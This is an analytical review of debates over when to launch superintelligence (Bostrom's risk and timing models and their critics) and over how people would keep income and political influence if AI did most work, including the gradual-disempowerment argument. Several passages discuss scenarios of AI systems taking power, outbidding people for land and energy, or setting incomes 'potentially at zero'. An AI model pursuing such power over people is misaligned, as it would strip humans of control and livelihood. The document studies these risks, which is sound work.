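Bostrom also considers what someone who could bring AGI forward should do. In the same scenario, for either level of risk, the best plan is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends heavily on the burst of progress, and the rates are illustrative rather than measured. If studying the finished system taught researchers little, hurrying to build it would lose years of safety work and gain little in return.

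He also models safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. In the scenario above, if nobody knows the initial risk, even these weak tests reduce the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3% and lengthen the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2. The benefit disappears if the people in charge launch regardless of the results.

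Somebody also has to be able to carry out the pause. A company with a lead over its rivals could use that lead to work on safety, but Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months. A government could order a longer pause, though an exemption for national security might move the work into military programmes with less democratic oversight and make it easier for a few people to seize power. An international ban might avoid this if inspectors could enforce it, but he worries that it would never end, or that the body enforcing it would become oppressive. For these reasons, he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

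### Wealth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off, with wealth as the main gain, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his central example, AI makes people 10% richer each year it runs, but each year also carries a 1% chance of human extinction. A planner who wants the greatest total wellbeing decides how many years to run it.

Another year of running the AI is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption, because the 10% gain is ten times the 1% risk. Jones starts with a value of about six times. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they need further purchases less and have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. People end up about 55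 times richer if they survive, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. Under a common alternative assumption, extra money loses its value faster, and the planner stops after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never starts.

As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that the total risk worth accepting is much greater if AI also lowers death rates. A person who already has plenty gains little from more wealth, but may value another decade of healthy life very highly. Under Bostrom's simple formula, halving the death rate would justify a risk of up to 50%, even if nobody became richer.

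The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medicine. For people who would get richer but not live longer, Jones's more cautious planner is the better guide, and that planner accepts a risk of only a few percent.

### What if only some people get the treatment?

Bostrom's models assume that a successful launch lowers the death rate for everyone. He discusses how people's interests in the timing differ, but says that other questions about who benefits, such as whether the country that leads in AI would gain more than others, are outside the paper's scope. The LessWrong commenter smith sfu ca asked why everyone should expect a longer life, when elites might keep the treatments for themselves or some countries might never get them. In the commenter's extreme example, only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires live for 1,400 years, which would raise average life expectancy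 by about four hours.

Bostrom doesn't calculate the effect of unequal access, but his formula is easy to extend. Let f be the fraction of people who get the treatment, and suppose that everyone else lives another 40 years, as they would have anyway. Launching then raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × (1,400f + 40(1 − f)) > 40

If one person in ten gets the treatment, the average after a successful launch is 176 years, and the limit on x is about 77%. If one in a hundred gets it, the average is 53.6 years and the limit is 25%. The table shows the same calculation with a 3% discount rate, and with a treatment that gives people 60 years instead of 1,400.

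| Share of people treated | Limit with 1,400 years | Limit with 1,400 years and a 3% discount rate | Limit with 60 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

With full access, every limit in the table is well above the 5% and 15% that experts' forecasts suggest. With 10% access, a 15% risk is too high in two of the three cases. So someone who fully accepts Bostrom's reasoning could still oppose a launch if they expect a modest treatment that reaches few people.

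Unequal access also makes waiting more attractive, because the treatment would have saved fewer of the people who die in the meantime. If the risk today is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best wait is eight months if everyone gets the treatment, 2.8 years if one person in ten does, and about 13 years if one in a hundred does.

These averages are a fair guide to each person's interests only if nobody knows who will get the treatment, as in a lottery. People who are sure to miss out gain nothing, so for them any risk is too high. With 10% access and a 70% risk, average life expectancy goes up, but nine in ten people face a 70% chance of death and gain nothing. If people knew in advance who would get the treatment, and fewer than half would, a majority would have reason to vote against the launch at any level of risk.

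A long delay before treatment arrives matters much less in this model than permanent exclusion. If everyone got the treatment 20 years after the launch, about 39% of people would die before then. The rest would gain so many years that the limit would fall only from 97% to 95%. The history of HIV drugs offers some support for both the delay and the exclusion scenarios. The drugs eventually reached most patients, but millions died without ever getting them.

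### Old against young

An average of 40 remaining years also obscures a conflict of interest between young and old. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country loses little by waiting, because she already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring. Suppose that waiting ten years would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 7%. Her chance of dying in those ten years is about 1%, so waiting raises her chance of reaching the new era from 80% to about 92%. An 85-year-old man with an average of five years left has about a 14% chance of living another ten years, if his yearly risk of death stays constant. Waiting therefore cuts his chance of reaching the new era from 80% to about 13%.

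Bostrom concludes that people who are old or seriously ill should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and healthy. He thinks poor people should also want an earlier launch, since their present lives are harder and they have less to lose. People in the poorest countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower.

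A prioritarian view, on which a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, therefore favours speed. It would give extra weight to the interests of a poor farmer with untreated heart disease, and to those of the 85-year-old if he counts as worse off. Bostrom distinguishes this extra weight from the point that the same benefit may do a poor person more good. Even if a rich person and a poor person would enjoy a hundred dollars equally, a prioritarian would rather give it to the poor person.

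This argument is weakened by its assumption that the worst-off people would get the treatment. In the past, they have waited longest for new medicines. A poor farmer who gets nothing from a successful launch has no reason to want an early one, however bad his situation is now. If rich patients got the treatment first, a prioritarian might prefer to wait for a credible plan to deliver it to everyone.

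People also disagree about who counts as worse off. An 85-year-old has little life left, but has already lived much longer than a 20-year-old. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens someone's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him to favour the 10-year-old merely for having lived less so far. He finds it more plausible to compare their whole lifespans, which would be the same without the medicine.

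Bostrom's "full cup" view would change the result far more. On this view it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer than that adds little, like pouring water into a full cup. Most of the 1,400 years would then count for little. Suppose a 20-year-old can expect to live 47 of the 50 years before she turns 70, and superintelligence would raise this to 49. If the quality of her life stayed the same, she should accept at most a 4% risk of catastrophe. A 75-year-old would have little to gain or lose from the launch. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would be significantly later if the full cup view were right.

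He thinks the view mistakes the usual circumstances of old age for old age itself. Many people wouldn't want decades more of pain, loneliness and failing memory, but they might want decades of youthful health among friends who were also staying alive. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, even when they are ill. It doesn't show that they would value life as much after 400 years, or settle whether younger people should bear a risk of death so that older people can have more time.

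### Longer lives without superintelligence

Several forum critics objected that Bostrom compares superintelligence with a future in which medicine hardly improves. If ordinary research could slow ageing in the next few decades, many people alive today could wait for a much safer launch. One critic pointed out that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. His main tables are calculated as if the chance were close to zero.

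Bostrom agrees that slower aging would matter. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years. Most people alive now could expect to live that long, and fewer people would die during the wait than during a ten-year wait at today's death rates. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the risk is 50% today, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fell to those of 20-year-olds when AGI arrived.

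Bostrom replied on the forum that research on ageing had made slow progress so far, and that AI might speed it up even without full superintelligence. He took this as a further reason to pause late instead of early. He gave no probability, so the objection stands. In the paper he doubts that AI just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. The same obstacles could slow a superintelligence's treatments, yet in his models death rates fall as soon as it launches.

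### Is 97% an acceptable risk?

Another commenter based an objection on one of Bostrom's own footnotes, which says that the risk figure can also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. Under the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the survivors. Nearly everyone would consider that trade monstrous. The commenter argued that the 97% chance of killing everyone may be even worse, because the trade would at least leave survivors to have children and carry on human life.

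Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a risk that high was acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance. These are fair points, although the relevant table in his paper is titled "Acceptable AI-risk". They also imply that life expectancy alone can't settle whether a launch is justified. The commenter noted that launching at a high risk is also optimal in the later models. Under the simplest timing model, if the risk today is 50% and safety work removes 5% of it each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 32%.

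### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for people who exist now. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a grandchild may want an earlier one for her grandmother's sake, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Concern for people who aren't yet born favours only caution, so it isn't offset in the same way.

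Even moderate concern for future generations can make the wait before launch much longer. One reader of the forum post reprogrammed the simplest timing model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for all future generations. With a 20% risk today and safety work removing a tenth of it each year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. In every case the reader tested, the wait grew to at least four years.

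Commenters disagreed about how much people care about human extinction. One cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, didn't see extinction as uniquely bad. Another replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if people lived happily for the rest of their lives. Bostrom wrote that he considers the person-affecting view only one voice in a "moral parliament", and that its implications are worth knowing before anyone weighs it against the others.

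Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He expects that ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey showing the opposite. Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He would not require everyone to agree, since this would amount to a ban.

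Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a related point on the forum: in the comparison with surgery, a patient can refuse an operation for any reason, including reasons that have nothing to do with living longer. In Bostrom's analysis, he argued, a planner adds up everyone's welfare and decides for them. Bostrom answered that a patient normally has the final say, and that working out the risks and benefits can help the patient choose. People can study what different choices would lead to, he wrote, without settling who ought to make them. He also thought the process that actually decides the matter will probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

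This answers the charge that he wants to overrule people, but it leaves the comparison with surgery incomplete. A surgical patient both takes the risk and gets the benefit. A company or government that launched superintelligence would take the risk on behalf of billions of people, some of whom might never get the treatment. Under Häggström's rule, the company or government would have to tell them beforehand how likely they were to get it.

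## How would people get an income if AI did most of the work?

Most people pay for food, housing and medicine out of wages, their own or a relative's. Governments also raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. If AI did most of the work, the economy could produce far more while workers earned less. People would then need to own some of the machines or receive payments from those who did.

### Why machines can raise or lower the labour share

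The labour share is the part of a country's income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Capital is everything besides labour that helps produce goods and services, such as machines, buildings, software and land.

New machines can raise or lower the labour share, which is the share of income that goes to workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain this with hammers. A person with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so hammers lose value as they become plentiful. The workers who swing them become more valuable, and the labour share rises. If hammers could swing themselves, the thousandth would be nearly as useful as the first. Nobody would need to pay people to swing them, so the labour share would fall.

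Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly firms switch between machines and workers when prices change. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, imagines that wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker. The elasticity is then 2, and spending on equipment rises by about 9% relative to spending on workers, so the labour share falls. If firms used only 5% more equipment per worker, the elasticity would be 0.5 and the labour share would rise.

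The dividing line is an elasticity of 1, and most estimates are below it. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the US. So far, machines as a whole have made workers more valuable, even though particular machines have put many people out of work. AI that could do nearly every job would be different because it could replace labour much more easily.

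### A richer economy with lower wages

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and services a year and the labour share is 60%. AI then raises output tenfold, the labour share falls to 5%, and the population stays the same.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Total wages | 60 | 50 |
| Capital income | 40 | 950 |
| Revenue from a 5% tax on capital income | 2 | 47.5 |

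Total wages fall by a sixth, to 50, although the economy is ten times as rich. But a 5% tax on capital income would now raise about 47, nearly as much as all wages. If the government paid the money out equally and capital had few owners, almost all of it would go to workers, giving them a total income of about 97, compared with 60 at the start.

A tax of just over 1% would replace the lost wages, while keeping workers' share of the economy at 60% would take a tax of 58%. On these numbers, preventing absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, would cost far less than preventing relative disempowerment, in which their share of influence shrinks.

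Wages need not fall. If output grows tenfold, total wages fall only if labour's share of output drops below 6%. If output only doubles, they fall once that share drops below 30%. The greatest risk to workers is therefore AI that replaces many people without making the economy much richer, because wages would be more likely to fall and there would be less capital income to tax.

### Has AI already reduced workers' share?

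Workers' share of US income is the lowest on record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, in a series that goes back to 1947. It was 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure that includes government workers, and reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which pay and benefits make up less than half of national income.

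AI can't have caused most of this decline. Phillips shows that the labour share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, which was long before companies had chatbots. It has fallen 13.5 percentage points since 1960 but is only a little more than one point below that range. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, names automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes, and all three were under way decades ago.

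If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. It grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than in the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far predate AI. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the latest quarter, but one quarter is too short to show a trend.

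Hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation over the same year, so workers got slightly richer while their share of income shrank. Company profits grew much faster, by 9% in the second quarter alone, according to Crosby. Phillips notes that some researchers think AI is already holding down pay while raising profits.

Hiring data give more reason to suspect AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Companies are mostly hiring fewer people rather than laying them off. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

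The study also found that the share of job adverts that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% lower than usual in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This difference is better evidence that AI is reducing entry-level hiring than the national totals are, because higher interest rates affect every industry. It still isn't conclusive, since industries that use a lot of AI may also have hired the most people during the pandemic. AI may well be making it harder for young people to start office careers, but it explains little of the long fall in the labour share.

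### Three stages of automation

These figures come from an economy that still needs most of its workers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, study what would happen as it came to need fewer. In their model, output (Y) requires physical capital (K), which includes computers and robots, and cognitive work (S). People (H) and AI software (AI) both supply cognitive work:

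Y = F(K, S)

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight on human work, and ω determines how well AI can replace it. If ω is 1, cognitive work is a weighted sum of what people and AI do, so AI could do all of it alone. If ω is negative, an economy without people produces nothing, however much AI it has.

In the first stage, AI is a tool and ω is negative. Output rises, but human thinking is still scarce, so workers keep a stable share of income in the long run.

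At the second stage, AI does some essential tasks alone while others still need people. Workers move to the remaining tasks, where their pay rises because their labour now limits how much can be produced. Inequality may stay high longer than at the first stage, but it eventually returns towards its earlier level.

At the third stage, AI can do every essential task. ω is now above zero, and the labour share falls towards zero.

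The share of income that goes to AI software also falls towards zero at the third stage. Companies can copy software onto any suitable computer, so computers and robots become the scarce resources, and their owners end up with nearly all income. Software companies might do extremely well for a while before that. The fall in software's share depends on competition, and the model deliberately leaves out market power. A company with the only good AI system could keep charging a high price for it.

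### Which policies would still work?

Growiec and colleagues use the model to compare ways of sharing the income. Most of these methods fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Universal basic capital instead gives everyone a stake in the capital itself and the right to its returns.

| Policy | Does it reduce income inequality under full automation? |
| --- | --- |
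| Universal basic capital | Yes, and it also spreads ownership |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots, paid out as basic income | Yes, but ownership stays concentrated |
| Permits to build computers and robots, with the proceeds paid out as basic income | Yes, and they are harder to evade than a tax because builders pay in advance |
| Tax on land or energy, paid out as basic income | Yes, but less reliably |
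| Tax on consumption, paid out as basic income | Somewhat, unless AI uses much of the output for purposes other than human consumption |
| Tax on the use of AI software, paid out as basic income | Not in the long run, because software earns a vanishing share of income |

A tax on AI software could raise useful money early on, while software companies are earning large profits. A government that relied on it permanently would lose its revenue as automation advanced.

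A basic income also has to grow with the economy. If a fixed payment equals a tenth of output today, it will equal only a hundredth once output has grown tenfold. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying the payment to total capital income. They expect capital owners to lobby against this, since every increase would come out of their returns.

Universal basic capital automatically grows with the economy, because people own part of what is growing. But people must not be able to sell their stakes. Otherwise someone with a hospital bill might sell, and ownership would become concentrated again.

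The comparison assumes that AI systems don't take power. If they did, tax policy wouldn't matter, because they would set people's incomes, "potentially at zero", as Growiec and colleagues put it. The comparison also assumes that governments would keep collecting and sharing the money when they no longer needed workers, which is a separate question.

### Would owners of capital end up with everything?

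Trammell and Patel start from the third stage. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more than poor people and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because as the rich accumulated machines, machines became less valuable and workers more valuable, which limited the gap. Full automation would remove that limit.

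Income would then depend almost entirely on what people own, and ownership is very unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

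Many others own mainly a home. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Shares in start-ups could gain the most, but the public mostly can't buy them. Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at, for example, 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich also saved more and earned more on their savings, inequality would keep growing.

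They conclude that a high, progressive, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The tax would have to be worldwide because investors could easily move their money. If capital earned 5% a year, an investor who put all new money into a low-tax country would take about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one. At 100%, it would take a year. Robot factories would also need no local workers, so investors could build them almost anywhere.

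Poor countries would also lose their main way of getting richer. Trammell and Patel point out that for about 75 years the poorest countries have grown faster than the richest on average, because they could import modern equipment that made their workers much more productive. If machines didn't need workers, importing them would no longer have this effect. Oil or minerals could help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners often own them. A US national tax collected in California might pay for a generous basic income in the US without sending any money to Kenya.

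### The economists' replies

Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but thinks the labour share would fall to zero only under extreme conditions. Machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital would have to grow without limit. For capital to keep growing, each new machine must earn enough to cover its own loss of value and to persuade someone to save instead of spend. AI hardware goes out of date fast. If it loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, every new machine has to earn 33% of its value a year, no matter how many already exist. Once returns fall below that, the capital stock stops growing, perhaps with 70% or 80% of income going to capital.

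If capital's share stopped at 80% in the tenfold economy, total wages would be 200, more than three times what they were before AI. In Albrecht's model, adding capital alone doesn't lower wages. They fall only if the technology makes people's work less valuable, which many people fear AI will do. His reply is therefore a good reason to doubt that the labour share would fall to zero, but it doesn't rule out a fall to 5%.

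Albrecht's second objection is that a tax on capital would hurt the people it was meant to help. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will save less once capital is taxed. Firms will then have fewer machines, and workers will produce and earn less. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

He gives no figures for this, but his model can be used to test the 5% tax in the example above. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 2, and people save less until their after-tax return recovers to its original level. Output would eventually shrink from 1,000 to about 263. Wages would fall from 50 to about 26 and the tax would raise only about 12, so workers would be worse off even if they got all the revenue. The effect is so large because returns fall very slowly as capital accumulates in a highly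 automated economy, so a small rise in the return that firms must earn can make a huge amount of capital unprofitable.

Real savers would probably respond less strongly, and the full adjustment could take decades. Still, the calculation shows that we can't assume the tax would raise 47.5. In Trammell and Patel's own scenario, where capital never stops growing, the tax would slow growth instead of shrinking the economy, and there would be hardly any wages left to lose. They accept slower growth to limit inequality.

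A tax on spending might avoid much of the problem. Albrecht mentions the economist Basil Halperin's suggestion that governments could still tax consumption or land. Trammell and Patel agree, in a note they added in January 2026, that a flat tax on consumption wouldn't discourage saving, since people would pay it no matter when they spent the money. If owners spent half of their 950 and reinvested the rest, a 10% tax on their spending would raise the same 47.5. But they would still own nearly all the capital. Trammell and Patel want to tax capital itself partly because they think ownership brings power as well as income.

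### Could people manage without redistribution?

Some people hope AI will make goods so cheap that people need little income. Wages in the tenfold economy are measured by what they can buy, so they already account for lower average prices, but particular households could do better or worse than average. Suppose a family spends half its income on rent, and everything except rent becomes 90% cheaper. Its cost of living falls by 45%, so it could lose up to 45% of its income without being worse off. But if it lost its only wage, it still couldn't pay the rent.

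Another argument that people would keep paid work uses comparative advantage, the idea that everyone gains if each person specialises in what they do relatively best. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still benefits from hiring him, because her time is worth more in court. Similarly, people might keep bookkeeping jobs while AI did medical research, even if AI were better at both. Lewis describes a 2024 essay by David Oks that used this argument against fears of mass unemployment, and a 2026 reply that its assumptions may not hold for AI (*AI Job Loss and the Limits of Comparative Advantage*).

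Comparative advantage may leave people with useful work to do, but it doesn't guarantee them a living wage. Growiec and colleagues point out that people whose jobs AI can do will earn no more than it costs to have AI do them. If an hour of AI bookkeeping costs one dollar, no firm will pay a human bookkeeper more than a dollar for the same work. Comparative advantage is most reassuring while computers are scarce and using them for bookkeeping is therefore expensive. As companies built more computers, the most a bookkeeper could earn would fall.

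People may also prefer that other people do some kinds of work, such as childcare, live music or sport. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied to Trammell and Patel in *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he sees the decline of farm work as evidence that people find new and valuable things to do when machines take over their old work.

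This is the best of the optimistic arguments, because people would still want services from other people even if AI could do the work perfectly well. If people in the tenfold economy spent a fifth of their income on such services, total wages would be at least 200. Farming is a weaker guide, because people who left it moved to work that machines of the time couldn't do. The new jobs would have to depend on customers preferring a human, and if a few owners had most of the money, many people's wages would depend on those owners' tastes.

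Governments could also create such jobs. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, who wants to use revenue from AI to employ more people in care, education and public services. He thinks full employment lets workers turn down a bad job for a better one. People who live on a fixed payment lack that bargaining power, even if the payment is generous.

Finally, people could live on their investments. Capital income in the example rises almost 24-fold, so someone who got $1,000 a year from a small investment before AI might get nearly $24,000 after it. Even modest savings could replace a wage if they grew as fast as capital in general. But Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, directly or indirectly. People with no savings would get no income this way.

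### Could AI make land and energy unaffordable?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Trammell and Patel give a reason to expect this to take a long time. Natural resources earn about 5% of world income, and that share has been flat or falling. They think the share would approach 100% only if robots and solar panels filled the world.

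Even if resources keep earning a constant 5% of income, people could still suffer badly. In the tenfold economy, resource owners' income rises from 5 to 50. Because the amount of land stays the same, the average rent on an acre rises tenfold, while total wages fall by a sixth. People with only their wages could rent about a twelfth as much land as before, or about a sixth with the revenue from the 5% tax. When supply is fixed, what people can afford depends on their share of income, so relative disempowerment can cause real hardship.

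Land varies, though, and AI companies may not want the places where people live. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. Energy isn't in fixed supply, since companies can build more power stations. Rising demand would do the most harm if it outpaced construction.

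*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes places where data centres are already putting pressure on electricity supplies, although they also run many services besides AI. Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but in Ireland their share rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. In West London, where they had taken up much of the local grid's capacity, some housing developers heard that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. In Virginia, a study for the state legislature estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity costs.

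These are real burdens, but they are far from making necessities unaffordable for people with wages. An extra $37 a month would matter much more to someone who had lost their job to AI. Governments can also decide who pays. Ireland, for example, now requires new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match the power they request from the grid, and to add renewable supply.

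## Would governments and markets still serve people they did not need?

A tax on capital helps people only if a government collects it and pays it out. Governments do this today partly because they need healthy, educated and cooperative workers. Some researchers argue that once AI did the work, governments and companies would gradually stop serving the public, without anyone planning it. Critics reply that people would still own property, vote, and have AI advisers to warn them. Countries that rely on oil income offer a partial test, because their governments depend less on their citizens' work. Life expectancy in some of these countries is nearly as high as in Norway, while in others it is almost 20 years lower.

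### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. The economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well today. Companies make things that customers want, and most governments build roads and schools. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep it going. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without human work and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep enough people fed, trained and willing to take part.
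3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some incentives already reward things that harm people. A company can earn more from an app that users can't put down than from one that is good for them. AI would help companies follow such incentives more effectively.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so a problem in one makes the others worse. A company can spend its profits on lobbying for rules that increase its profits.
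6. If all three drift away from what people want, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the worst case, they could not even feed themselves.

The argument rests mainly on a government's dependence on its people, and doesn't require an AI system that seeks power. This dependence is easiest to see in a crisis. Suppose a president cancels an election. Civil servants can refuse to carry out the order. Workers can strike, which also cuts tax revenue. Soldiers may decline to shoot at a crowd that includes their relatives. A president who expects all this may never try. If AI ran the offices, the factories and the drones, people could no longer resist in any of these ways. Breaking the constitution would then be much less risky for the president, even if its text had not changed.

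David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, put the point more strongly in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated people well for the past 200 or 300 years because freedom and private property made countries richer and stronger. His main example is Prussia, which began educating ordinary people in the 1700s. He says armies with muskets were beating the older mix of knights and poorly armed peasants, and a musket army needed soldiers with some schooling. The elites disliked educating ordinary people, but military competition forced them to do it. He argues that competition could also push states to take away the power it once pushed them to give ordinary people.

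Duvenaud also gives examples from Canada. He believes the government ended COVID lockdowns sooner than health officials wanted because it needed people back at work. In 2025 the province of New Brunswick banned walks in the woods because of the fire risk, but let industrial work continue. These examples fit his theory but are weak evidence for it. Voters were also tired of lockdowns, so a government that cared only about votes might have lifted them just as soon.

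The claim that institutions serve people fairly well today is also open to question. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum post, points out that the argument assumes institutions are still responsive enough for people to notice problems and correct them. If they are not, people may fail to notice the drift at all, which would make the danger greater. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment do not explain their social mechanisms in enough detail. This criticism is fair, because the six claims explain why a government might care less about its citizens, but not which protections it would remove first or how it would get away with it.

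### How the economy, the state and culture could fail together

Today people can often use one system to correct another. When factories poison a river, voters can demand a law against it. When a government lies, journalists can expose the lie, and businesses that need reliable information may support the journalists.

Suppose AI companies pay most of a country's taxes. They ask for cheaper electricity and looser rules, and the government agrees because it needs their tax revenue. Voters object, but many get their news from AI systems that the same companies supply, and they can't strike because they no longer have jobs. Any one of these problems would be manageable without the other two.

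Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar process, in which each decision to hand over a task may be reasonable, but together these decisions weaken the institutions people could use to change course. People would lose actual influence even though they kept their formal authority.

Culture is the least developed part of the argument. Duvenaud starts from the claim that societies with very harmful beliefs used to die out or copy their neighbours. His example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. That check is already weaker, because people are richer and more cultures have merged. AI would weaken it further by producing much of what people read and watch, and eventually by exchanging ideas with other AI systems. A group whose beliefs were bad for its human members could still prosper if machines did all its work.

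Duvenaud's example of a first step is GPT-4o, an AI model that OpenAI tried to retire in August 2025. So many users had become attached to it that the company brought it back. The interviewer didn't see how this was disempowerment. Duvenaud said that in itself it wasn't, since people asked for something and got it. But he thinks it shows how readily people will campaign for resources to go to AI systems. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* goes further and discusses why the goal of aligning AI with humanity might become unpopular.

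### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to make governments less dependent on their citizens' work, as oil wealth can. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse." One explanation is that a government with oil wells doesn't need productive taxpayers. Such countries are called rentier states because they live on rent from a resource instead of their citizens' work. AI costs a great deal to build, a few companies and states will probably control it, and it could also bring in revenue without workers.

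AI could remove a government's financial reason to fund schools. Suppose a year of school costs the government $10,000 per child and later brings in $30,000 in extra tax. The government gains by paying for it. If AI did every job the child might have trained for, the extra tax would be zero, and the government would save money by closing the school. It might still fund the school because voters want it to, as it does with care for dying patients.

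*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, adds that such AI would make those who already hold power more effective and harder to displace. Most people could no longer rise in the usual way, by selling their skills to someone who needs them.

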